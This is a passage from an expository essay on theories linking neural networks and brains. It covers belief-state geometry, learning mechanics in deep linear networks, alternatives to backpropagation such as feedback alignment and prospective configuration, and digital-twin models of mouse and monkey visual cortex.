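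The theory comes from computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. One of its theorems implies that any recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must keep, in its internal state, all the information from the past that helps predict the future. But like the theorem on natural latents, this theorem doesn't determine how the network arranges that information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the bit task perfectly without a linear representation of beliefs. The linear layout is therefore an experimental finding about trained networks and doesn't follow from the theorem.

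Some evidence suggests that this layout isn't specific to transformers. In 2024, Keenan Pepper found belief-state geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same sources. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied how transformers compute it, given that attention processes earlier symbols in parallel while Bayesian updating goes one step at a time. They modified the Bayesian equations to account for parallel processing and could then predict the attention patterns and intermediate representations of small transformers. This is encouraging for a general theory because it separates the information a predictor needs from how a particular architecture computes it.

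The main limitation is scale. The sources in Shai and colleagues' experiments had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, while language has a vast number of states. Two independent variables with 10 values each have 100 joint states, so a belief about them needs 99 numbers in general. A network that treats the variables separately needs only 18. If it has many variables that rarely matter at the same time, it could also use superposition. Shai and colleagues expect some form of compression in realistic systems, but their theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions a network will keep. Their 2024 experiments also didn't test whether the networks use the beliefs they represent to compute their next beliefs.

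Animals seem to maintain beliefs of this kind. In 2017, Clara Starkweather and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in mice that smelled an odour and then waited a variable time for a reward. When the reward always came, the neurons responded less to it after longer delays, presumably because the mouse increasingly expected it. When 10% of trials had no reward, the response grew with the delay. A belief state explains the difference, because the longer the mouse waits, the less likely it is that a reward is still coming, so a late reward is more surprising. If no reward has come by the time half of them would have arrived, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 0.90 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and by the time 90% would have arrived, it is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47.

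This experiment shows that the brain's reward predictions depend on a belief about a hidden state, but not that populations of neurons arrange such beliefs as transformers do. A closer test would train animals on sequences from a source like the one with the random bits, fit a linear map from recorded activity to the correct beliefs, and check the map on new sequences. Comparing belief distances with next-symbol distances would give a numerical prediction before anyone looked at the neurons. An animal might fail this test because it keeps track only of the distinctions that affect what it should do, whereas Shai and colleagues trained their networks to predict every symbol.

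## Could a theory of how networks learn also describe how brains learn?

Superposition and belief-state geometry mostly describe what a system contains after it has learned. Some researchers think a theory should start with the learning process, because a network's learning rules are far simpler than what it learns.

### The recipe and the result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which are much harder to understand than the code. They argue that, for now, the best way to understand such a network is through its objective (the loss it minimises), its architecture and its learning rule. They conjecture that the same is true of brains. Blake Richards and colleagues made a similar argument to neuroscientists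 that year.

Their argument depends on whether a skill can be compressed into a short description. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and recognising objects seems more like Go in this respect. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from a principle, so a complete description of what the adult knows has to include them. The instructions for building a learner, however, are limited in length, since human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits.

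*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) matches each ingredient of a trained network to a question about the brain. Architecture corresponds to the structure an animal starts with, and training data to its experience. The objective would explain why neurons in a region respond as they do, and the learning rule would explain how the brain adjusts those neurons. The training data are harder to fit into a theory than the other ingredients. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an explanation of vision must include all of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, or whether some summary statistics would be enough.

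The objective may not be simple either. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain optimises many cost functions, which differ between areas and change during development. A recipe also leaves a lot unexplained. One recipe can produce several different solutions, as it did with the 400 recurrent networks trained on a single task. And just as a dog breeder can produce a good sheepdog without knowing how its liver works, someone can use a recipe without understanding how the resulting system works.

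Lillicrap and Kording also distrust the comparison between brains and gases. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. They conclude that no compact description of the brain could do what the brain does in a complicated world. I think this is probably right, but a short equation might still predict how quickly a person will learn, even if no short program could recognise everything that person can.

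### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are looking for equations of that kind. They call the theory "learning mechanics" because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging.

The first is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including the linear networks described below. The second is that networks become simpler as their size approaches infinity. Wide networks learn in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales their output. Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, in which a network of 200 units learned to imitate a network of three units. With a small output scale, the weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three units' weights. Theorists call this rich learning.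 With a large output scale, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Theorists call this lazy learning, because the network learns without developing new features.

The third line of evidence consists of simple empirical laws. The loss of a large model falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Another law concerns the curvature of the loss. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is hx²/2, where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into

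(1 − ηh)x

If the curvature h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 25 would multiply the distance by −1.5 at every step. When researchers train real networks on the whole dataset at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there.

Fourth, theorists have learned to separate the effects of the many settings a designer chooses. One result lets designers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. Finally, different systems behave alike. For example, two image generators with quite different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

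Simon and colleagues say the finished theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it starts from the basic equations of training, and "humble" means that it includes an account of where it fails. The present theory is already useful in places, as the transfer of learning rates shows. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents of the scaling laws in advance, so the best-known laws in the field are still observations without an agreed explanation.

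Learning mechanics has been described as the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Interpretability researchers discover things that need explaining, such as the trigonometry that networks use for modular addition, and theorists can then try to derive them from the training process. Theorists can also test common assumptions in interpretability, such as that features are directions and that only a few matter for any given input. A theory of training alone probably couldn't identify a detector for dogs' heads, since nobody can write down a formula for what a dog looks like.

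Simon and colleagues' replies to sceptics are mostly sensible. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory by saying that large networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took decades too. They admit that a full account of language models is far off, but say that partial theories can be useful before then. Some critics want a theory of data instead, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's worry about balloons. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary. This is a large concession, because one of their own open problems is how far anyone can summarise natural data.

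Very little of this work concerns brains. Simon and colleagues define a learning rule as a gradient-based update, and none of their ten open problems is about the brain. The most direct link to brains comes from their oldest solvable example.

### A network simple enough to solve

Imagine a chain of three units joined by two weights, w₁ and w₂, with no nonlinear step. If the input is 1, the output is a = w₁w₂. Let the correct output be s and the loss (s − a)²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

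dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a)/T

dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a)/T

where T sets the overall speed of learning. By the product rule, a then changes at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a)/T. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so each squared weight equals a. This gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/T

Learning starts slowly because a is tiny, speeds up, and slows down again as a approaches s. The solution is the S-shaped curve

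a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/T)]

where a₀ is the starting value. The output reaches half its final value when the second term in the brackets equals 1, which happens at

t = (T/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

Starting from 0.001, the output reaches the halfway point after 1.33T if s is 3 and after 3.45T if s is 1. With only one weight to learn, the equation would be da/dt = (s − a)/T, and the output would reach the halfway point after about 0.69T whatever the value of s.

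*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that a much larger linear network with two layers of weights behaves like a collection of these chains. Each chain learns one distinction in the data, and s measures how much of the data that distinction accounts for. The result requires the initial weights to be small and the inputs to be roughly uncorrelated.

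Their examples include a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that the two animals share four properties, the two plants share four others, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. A standard method called singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into independent patterns. What the animals have in common has a strength of √(2 × 4 + 1) = 3, while the difference between the canary and the salmon has a strength of 1. If both start from 0.001, the network learns as follows:

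| Time | What animals share | Canary versus salmon | Prediction that a canary can fly | Prediction that a salmon can fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 12% learned | 1% learned | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2T | 98% | 5% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3T | 100% | 29% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 4T | 100% | 75% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5T | 100% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At 2T, the network's output for whether salmon can fly is about 0.5, although none of its training examples show a salmon flying. It has learned what animals are like but can barely tell the two animals apart, so its best guess about flying is roughly the same for both. The mistake disappears as the network learns the finer distinction. A network with a single layer of weights never makes this kind of mistake, because it learns the broad and fine distinctions at the same rate.

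### Children and categories

Saxe and colleagues used these equations to explain several facts about how children learn. Children generally distinguish broad categories before narrow ones. What they know can change little for long periods and then reorganise abruptly. As they learn, they sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. They also become more careful with age about extending a new fact from one thing to another. The network extends a new fact about a pine to whatever it represents similarly, which early in training includes most other things.

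The theory even gives a condition for learning a category at all. Suppose that a category consists of K₁ items that tend to share K₂ properties, hidden among N₁ items and N₂ properties in total. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

C = SNR × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

where SNR measures how much more often the properties occur inside the category than outside it. The network learns nothing about the category if C is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. Reducing the category to 20 items lowers the coherence to 0.63.

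One short equation accounts for an impressive number of facts, but developmental psychologists already knew them, and simulations of more complicated networks had already reproduced many of them. Saxe and colleagues compared the patterns qualitatively and didn't fit the theory to the timing of any child's learning. The theory can also accommodate results that seem to contradict it. People often learn names like "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", whereas the basic version of the theory always predicts the fastest learning for the broadest category. Saxe and colleagues can produce an advantage for "bird" by assuming a different pattern of similarities among the items. They also suggest that there may be no conflict, because the naming studies involve older people. To rule out either explanation, someone would have to measure the statistics of what children encounter.

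A more demanding prediction applies to networks that solve their task with the smallest possible weights. The matrix of similarities between such a network's outputs should equal the square of the matrix of similarities between its internal representations. A distinction three times as strong as another internally should therefore be nine times as strong in behaviour. Researchers could check this with brain recordings and behaviour from the same people. Saxe and colleagues mentioned some evidence that behaviour separates categories more sharply than internal representations do, but said nobody had tested the exact relation in detail.

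### Tests on people and mice

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested an even earlier stage of learning in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. Most networks include constant offsets, like the b in the formula for a single unit. According to the mathematics, a network with these offsets will first learn the best answer it can give without using the input, which is the average of the correct answers. If half of all planets have a certain plant, the network will initially give that plant a score of 0.5 on every planet.

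Over three days, volunteers learned which pictures of plants went with which planets. Early in training, they chose the most widely shared plants too often, including for planets that didn't have them. A second group of volunteers made the same error, as did deep linear networks and convolutional networks. Linear networks without offsets didn't, so not every learner makes this error.

The result supports the theory, though not its claims about depth. People's bias faded quickly, more like that of the shallow networks than the deep ones. Rubruck and colleagues caution that numerical comparison is difficult because people and networks learn on such different timescales. They also found that correlations among the inputs can produce the bias without offsets, so they couldn't say what causes it in people.

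A study of mice provides better evidence for depth. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) trained 40 mice to turn a wheel when a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty mice reached 70% accuracy, in a median of 19 days. At first, the mice ignored the pattern and favoured one side to varying degrees. This early bias predicted their strategy weeks later. A mouse that favoured the right tended to learn about patterns on the right first. Because only one pattern appeared at a time, it could then do well by choosing left whenever it saw no pattern on the right.

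The researchers reproduced these histories with a small network with two layers of adjustable weights. Its behaviour depends on saddle points, which are settings of the weights where learning stalls even though a better setting exists. In the equation for the chain, a = 0 is a saddle point because da/dt is zero there. The network passed near a series of saddle points, and each matched a strategy that mice used. Simulations that got stuck near one resembled the mice that never learned. A one-layer version didn't develop the one-sided strategies or show the mice's long initial plateau in accuracy.

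This is one of the closest applications of learning mechanics to an animal so far, because the mathematics explains why a mouse's first few days predict its later ones. But Liebana and colleagues designed the network to fit these data, and depth wasn't enough by itself, because a fully connected version failed while one with a separate hidden unit for each input worked. A prediction about a different task, made before anyone trained the animals, would be much more convincing.

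### Why backpropagation is hard to find in a brain

The derivations for the chain and for larger linear networks assume that gradient descent adjusts the weights. In the chain, the rate of change of w₁ contains w₂. If the brain learned this way, the change in a synapse near the start of a pathway would depend on the strength of another synapse further along. Nerve fibres mostly carry signals in one direction, so the brain would need a separate return path whose strengths matched the forward ones. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem.

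Timing is another difficulty. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* notes that backpropagation produces an answer and learns from it in separate phases, so each unit must store its activity in between. Backpropagation also assumes that the learning signals don't change that activity, whereas in a living brain they strongly influence it.

Lillicrap and other colleagues proposed a way around weight transport in 2016, called feedback alignment. The return path has fixed random strengths, and the forward weights gradually adapt to them. To see how this works in the chain, replace w₂ in the first equation with a fixed number c:

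dw₁/dt = c(s − a)/T

Suppose that s is positive, c is −1 and both weights start at zero. The feedback has the wrong sign for positive weights, so it makes w₁ negative. The change in w₂ depends on w₁, so w₂ becomes negative too. Their product is positive, as it should be, and the network learns the correct answer.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, some neurons signal the errors, and the network's activity settles to reduce those errors before the weights change. With weak feedback, this can closely approximate backpropagation. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that settling first is a fundamentally different principle, called prospective configuration. The network first settles into the activity it should produce after learning, then changes its weights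 to make that activity more likely.

The difference matters when one cause has several effects. Suppose the sight of a kettle activates a hidden unit, which predicts both steam and a whistle, and all three connections have a weight of 1. One day the kettle steams but doesn't whistle. With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation reduces the weight from the kettle to the hidden unit and the weight from the hidden unit to the whistle to 0.8 each. The next time, the network's prediction for the whistle improves from 1 to 0.64, but its prediction for steam, which was correct, also falls from 1 to 0.8.

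With prospective configuration, the hidden activity h first settles at the value that minimises

(h − 1)² + h² + (1 − h)²

The three terms measure the mismatch between h and the sight of the kettle, the missing whistle and the steam. The minimum is at h = 2/3. The weights then change to support this new activity, and the connection to steam gets stronger. With a learning rate of 0.5, the network now predicts the whistle at 0.65 and steam at 0.93, so it has learned about as much about the whistle and forgotten much less about the steam.

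*‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, published in April 2026, describes a model of the cortex in which dedicated neurons carry the errors and learning never pauses. The errors' influence on ongoing activity can be adjusted. When it is weak, the model behaves like backpropagation, and when it is strong, the activity moves towards a target before the weights change. The paper shows that a cortex could learn in something like this way and lists measurements that could distinguish the model from its rivals, but experimenters still have to find out whether a real cortex does learn like this.

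The evidence about dopamine is more direct. In the simplest version of the temporal-difference account, dopamine broadcasts one number, the error in predicted reward, to a large part of the brain. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* simulated this for the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. When every neuron in the simulated striatum received the same signal, the model did no better than one that learned only in its output connections. It learned faster when different neurons could receive different signals.

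The mouse study suggests that real dopamine signals are also more specific. In one part of the striatum, dopamine reflected only errors in predictions based on the striped patterns the mouse was using. When Liebana and colleagues stimulated dopamine release there after mistakes, the mice changed their choices only for patterns on the side they relied on, whereas giving them water after mistakes affected all their choices. A model with a single overall error couldn't reproduce this difference, but one with a separate error for each pathway could. So at least some of the brain's teaching signals appear more detailed than a broadcast, though this is far from evidence for backpropagation.

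### Which results would survive another learning rule?

The chain is simple enough to compare learning rules directly. With fixed feedback of c = 1 and both weights starting at zero, w₂ always equals w₁²/2, and the output reaches half its final value after about 1.18T/s^(2/3). If the first weight stays at 1 and only the second learns, the chain behaves like a single-layer network.

| Learning rule | Time to half strength, s = 3 | Time to half strength, s = 1 |
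|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, starting from a = 0.001 | 1.33T | 3.45T |
| Fixed feedback, starting from zero | 0.57T | 1.18T |
| Only the second weight learns, starting from zero | 0.69T | 0.69T |

The network learns in the same order when fixed feedback replaces gradient descent. It also still makes temporary mistakes like the flying salmon, since these require only that it learn the broad distinction first. Both the order and the mistakes disappear when the first weight can't learn. These results therefore depend less on whether the brain uses backpropagation than on whether useful errors somehow reach its earlier layers.

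The long plateaus are more fragile. Under gradient descent, the wait grows as the starting value shrinks. For s = 1, reducing the starting value from one thousandth to one millionth doubles the wait to about 6.9T. With fixed feedback, zero is no longer a saddle point, and the wait stays at 1.18T. The length of an animal's plateau might therefore be evidence about its learning rule. However, random feedback in a larger network can mix distinctions that gradient descent keeps separate, so these numbers may not apply to larger networks.

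The bias that Rubruck and colleagues found would appear under almost any learning rule that corrects errors, and it appears even in networks with one layer, so finding it in people reveals little about how they learn. By contrast, the limit of 2/η on curvature comes directly from taking gradient steps with a fixed step size η, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the exponents of scaling laws may depend on the optimiser. The arguments from efficient coding and contravariance are about good solutions rather than how a system finds them, so they apply to a brain with a different learning rule only if that rule finds similar solutions.

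### Evolved wiring and lifelong learning

Saxe and colleagues model a learner that starts with almost no knowledge, while evolution gives animals a head start. DNA can't specify every connection, since a human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, far more than the number of bits in the genome. But it can favour some distinctions over others, which in the chain would mean a larger starting value. If the weaker distinction started at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it would reach half strength after 1.10T, before the stronger one at 1.33T. A theory of learning in animals therefore has to account for what evolution has already supplied, or it could predict the wrong order.

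The derivation also assumes that the learner sees every example equally often, in random order, and changes only slightly each time. A child might spend a month on a farm and then not see a cow for a year, and can remember a fact about cows after hearing it once. Networks that train on new material without revisiting the old often lose what they had learned, as when the kettle network came to predict steam less strongly. To describe a lifetime of learning, the equations would have to let the strength of each distinction vary with recent experience and explain what protects older knowledge.

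## Can interpreting a model trained on brain recordings explain the brain?

Nobody yet has equations that cover an animal's lifetime of learning, so some neuroscientists train an artificial network to imitate a brain that has already learned, and then interpret the network. Experiments on the animal itself are limited because electrodes reach only a few of its neurons and it gets tired. With the network, a researcher can read every unit, delete and restore any of them, and test a million pictures overnight.

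Some networks are trained directly on brain recordings, whereas the encoding models described earlier mostly used networks trained on another task, such as labelling photographs. A large network trained on brain recordings is called a brain foundation model, and a version fitted to one animal is often called a digital twin. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in the expectation that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did. Meta, Stanford and Neuralink each released or began building such a model in 2026.

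### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. The videos included *Mad Max*, according to Stanford University's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*.

Their network has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's point of view. Another takes in the mouse's running and the size of its pupils, which go along with changes in how the visual cortex responds. Both feed the core, which does most of the work and turns the video into a set of features fₖ. Finally, a readout predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one place in the image, p:

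predicted activity = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

Each neuron has its own weights w and place p, but all the neurons share the core. Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the other parts to new mice. They scored each neuron by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, corrected for noise. A network trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to get a median score above 0.65. With the frozen core, less than half an hour was enough.

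The models also predicted responses to moving dots, drifting stripes and other stimuli unlike any in their training data. A model that worked only on natural videos would be useless for most experiments that use it in place of a brain. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over earlier models to the larger dataset.

Data from one mouse can help predict the activity of another mouse's neurons. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* attributes this to patterns of activity that many neurons produce together. These patterns are similar across animals doing the same thing, so a network can learn them from pooled recordings.

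Researchers can also keep using a digital twin after its mouse has died. Mapping the wiring in the MICrONS dataset destroyed the tissue, which ruled out further recordings. Each recording session had provided about 42 minutes of training data. The frozen core raised the median scores for these sessions from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Ding and colleagues then used a twin of this kind to look for two-part neurons in MICrONS. But even with a score of 0.76, the twin explains only about 58% of the variance that a perfect model could.

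Wang and colleagues trained the model only to predict activity, but they could also use it to tell apart anatomical types of neuron, so it captures real differences between neurons. However, it poorly represents how signals travel between them. It predicts the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex and in higher visual areas from the same core, so no step in the model corresponds to one area sending signals to the next. Someone who traced the circuits inside the core could easily mistake them for pathways in the mouse's brain.

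### Meta's model of human brain scans

In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts human brain activity in response to video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes over 1,000 hours of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) from 720 people. It reports that TRIBE v2 is several times as accurate as traditional linear encoding models and can predict responses to new stimuli and in new people.

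*Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images*, from The Decoder, adds that the model's predictions often matched the typical response better than any one person's scan did. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a single scan is noisy. Suppose half the variance in each person's scan comes from a response everyone shares and the rest from noise and individual differences. Each scan would then correlate with the shared response at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model whose predictions correlated with the shared response at 0.8 would match it better than any of the scans, but would still leave 36% of its variance unexplained.

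TRIBE v2 may be useful for planning experiments, but it is poorly suited to interpretability research. It relies on "frozen pretrained feature extractors", according to the documentation for Brain Encoding Response Generator, a software package that includes it. These are other AI models whose weights stayed fixed. Users also need access to Llama 3.2, one of Meta's language models, to run TRIBE v2. Much of what a researcher found inside it would therefore be what the pretrained models had learned from text, sound and video. The brain scans affected only how the later parts of the system use the features those models extract.

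The scans are also too coarse to reveal circuits, since each patch of tissue they measure contains a huge number of neurons. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, researchers including Jean-Rémi King, who helped develop TRIBE v2, caution that the model's predictions still need to be tested in experiments.

### Shrinking a model of V4

The strongest case for interpreting a model trained on brain recordings comes from V4, the area of the monkey's visual cortex where Pasupathy and Connor found neurons that respond most strongly to curves. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) first built a large network to predict how individual V4 neurons in macaques respond to any image. They alternated between recording and training, so that each round of training could guide the next round of recording. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), where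 Benjamin Cowley works, says the network outperformed competing models by more than 30%.

But the network had 60 million parameters, which made it about as hard to understand as the neurons. In *Interpretable modeling of neurons in cortical area V4*, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2020) had run into the same difficulty with models that used hundreds of filters, and had also tried compression.

Cowley's team compressed the network by distillation and pruning. In distillation, a small network is trained to copy the large one's predictions. The large network can provide predicted responses to as many pictures as the small one needs, whereas a monkey will look at only a limited number. In pruning, researchers remove parts of a network that contribute little to its predictions. The compact models had roughly 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer than the large network, and were about as accurate. The laboratory's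 announcement gives the reduction as a factor of 1,000, as does an earlier conference abstract, *Identifying and adaptively perturbing compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, 2022), from when the large network had 90 million parameters.

Once the models were small, the researchers could see that models of different neurons begin with similar filters for simple features like edges and colours. They diverge at a later step, which Cowley and colleagues call consolidation, where each model combines the shared features in its own way. Some end up responding most to strong edges and lots of curves. In Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), Cowley says that these neurons respond strongly to the arranged fruit in a supermarket.

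Others respond to small dots. The team analyzed the model of one of these dot detectors to find which computations were necessary and sufficient for its preference, and proposed a circuit that could carry them out in V4. Cowley suggests that dot-preferring neurons may help monkeys notice eyes. That's plausible, because primates pay a lot of attention to eyes, but other things that matter to monkeys, such as berries, also look like dots. We also can't tell from a model of one neuron's responses what the rest of the brain uses them for.

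The team also tested the compact models on the monkeys' neurons. They used the models to design images that should make a V4 neuron respond as strongly as possible, and to find slight changes to images that should greatly alter its response. The second test is demanding because a model can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still be wrong about which details matter, as the metamers made from vision networks showed. The team also ran experiments on the properties of the dot detectors.

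All these tests concern which images make a neuron fire. The circuit that Cowley and colleagues proposed for dot detection is still a hypothesis. In Pecchia's *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision*, their colleague Matt Smith describes the models as a way to develop hypotheses to test in the laboratory.

Compression is still informative, since it shows that a V4 neuron's behaviour is much simpler than a network with 60 million parameters would suggest. The team also found that models of neurons in the primary visual cortex and IT cortex could shrink a lot. It's a bigger leap to conclude, as Cowley does in the Michigan Public article, that AI systems could probably be smaller and still do a better job. Each compact model predicts only one of V4's many neurons, and no single neuron has to perform a whole task such as recognising a friend with a new haircut.

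### Two circuits with the same responses

A made-up example shows why it is hard to get from a neuron's responses to its circuit. Suppose that a neuron responds to a small bright dot but not to a large bright patch. Let c be 1 if the centre of its part of the image is bright, and let s be 1 if the surroundings are bright. The neuron's response is

r = max(0, c − s)

In circuit A, the subtraction happens in V4, where inhibitory cells detect the bright surroundings and silence the neuron. In circuit B, it happens much earlier, perhaps in the retina, and the V4 neuron simply receives the result. Now suppose that an experimenter switches off the inhibitory cells in V4:

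| Image | Both circuits, intact | Circuit A, inhibition off | Circuit B, inhibition off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dot (c = 1, s = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Large patch (c = 1, s = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring with a dark centre (c = 0, s = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intact circuits respond identically to every picture, so a network trained on pictures and responses could end up with either one, however much data it had. The result might depend on the architecture its designers chose, or on an accident of pruning. The network would correctly predict what the neuron responds to, but it might compute those responses differently from the brain.

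Recent work with digital twins often stops at this point. For example, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons that some features excite and others suppress, based partly on recordings from 453 neurons in the primary visual cortex of macaques and 394 in V4. The paper identifies what these neurons respond to, but not which cells suppress them.

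Making the model smaller helps a little. By the logic of contravariance, a network with few spare units has fewer ways to perform its task, so separately trained compact models might converge on the same circuit. But the smallest circuit for modeling one neuron needn't be the one that uses the fewest resources in a brain. If the retina already subtracts the surroundings for other purposes, circuit B requires nothing extra from V4, even if circuit A makes a smaller model.

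Researchers could settle the matter by making the same change in the model and in the animal. They would delete a unit from the compact model and write down how the model's response to each picture should change. They would then silence the corresponding cells in the monkey and compare the results. In the example, a response to large patches would rule out circuit B. Real cases would be messier, because one unit may stand for a hundred cells, and silencing those cells would affect other neurons too. A wiring map could provide a separate check, since circuit A requires inhibitory connections onto the dot-preferring neuron from cells that respond to its surroundings.

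When rival models make different predictions for some pictures, an easier test is to show the animal those pictures. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses this strategy of provoking disagreement in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). It can eliminate many bad models with little effort, but it can't distinguish between two that make the same predictions for every picture.

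### Prediction and explanation

In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether understanding this requires a model of the body. The Transmitter reported that neuroscientists are divided about the value of these models.

Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick asked a similar question a year earlier in *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025). Serre says in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* that a model can predict people's responses very accurately by mechanisms that don't match those in their brains. Pavlick adds, "You can't explain one black box with another black box." But she thinks a theory of how an AI system works would be an interesting candidate theory of how people do the same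 thing. She considers it extremely unlikely that the two work in exactly the same way, but also pretty unlikely that they have nothing in common.

The best reply to the black-box objection is that a network is much easier to examine than a brain. Cowley and colleagues examined one and found something in it that experimenters can look for in the brain. Whether this works in general depends on whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind the data or just a collection of shortcuts.

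The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a discouraging example. Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces on the planets, its answers implied an incorrect law of gravity that changed depending on which part of the data they examined. The transformer had apparently learned many local rules instead of one general law.

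The transformers in the belief-state experiments did better, because they represented the hidden states of their simple sources. But both teams knew the right answer in advance. Nobody knows it for the visual cortex, so researchers can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it represents the process that produced the recordings.

Even a network that had learned the right structure might be too complicated to help. The essay on why neural foundation models work compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story in which cartographers make a map as large as their empire and nobody can learn anything from it. Some researchers have tried to make a brain foundation model more readable with sparse autoencoders, but this adds a third network whose reliability is disputed. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse with four variables. By that standard, a model with 12,000 parameters per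 neuron is good progress but still far from a law.

Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests treating AI models less like theories of the brain and more like mice or fruit flies. Like those animals, the models are complicated systems that nobody designed to test a neuroscientific hypothesis, so researchers should experiment on them. In her best example, language models that have only processed text can predict activity in regions of the auditory cortex that respond to speech sounds. Longer written words usually contain more sounds, so a model that tracks the number of letters can predict activity in a brain region that tracks sounds. When her group disrupted the models' information about word length, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

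This is a good use of interpretability, because it explained a successful prediction and showed that the model and the brain were doing different things. The researchers suspected a problem only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood, and Toneva warns that similar coincidences could mislead them in less familiar regions. Disrupting the model shows only what its predictions depend on. To find out what the auditory cortex depends on, researchers would have to vary the number of sounds separately from the number of letters, or interfere with the cortex itself.

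The comparison with mice is also imperfect because language models share no ancestry with us. Biologists expect many findings in mice to apply to people because the two species inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. Toneva's substitute for shared ancestry is brain-tuning, which further trains a language model on brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching films. She reports that tuned models can predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that these predictions rely on more than word length. This makes the models better model organisms, but they could still produce the same responses as the brain through a different circuit.

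### Does the model need a body?

A model trained only on recordings of neurons may attribute the body's contribution to the brain. Suppose someone nudges your arm x centimetres off course. Your muscles and tendons are springy and pull it back with a force of 3x. Your brain detects the error and sends a command of strength x, which adds a force of x, for a total of 4x. A model that predicts the force from the brain's command alone will fit perfectly if it multiplies the command by 4, but it will wrongly attribute all of the force to neurons. If an anaesthetist then blocked the nerve, the model would predict no force, but the arm would still spring back with a force of 3x.

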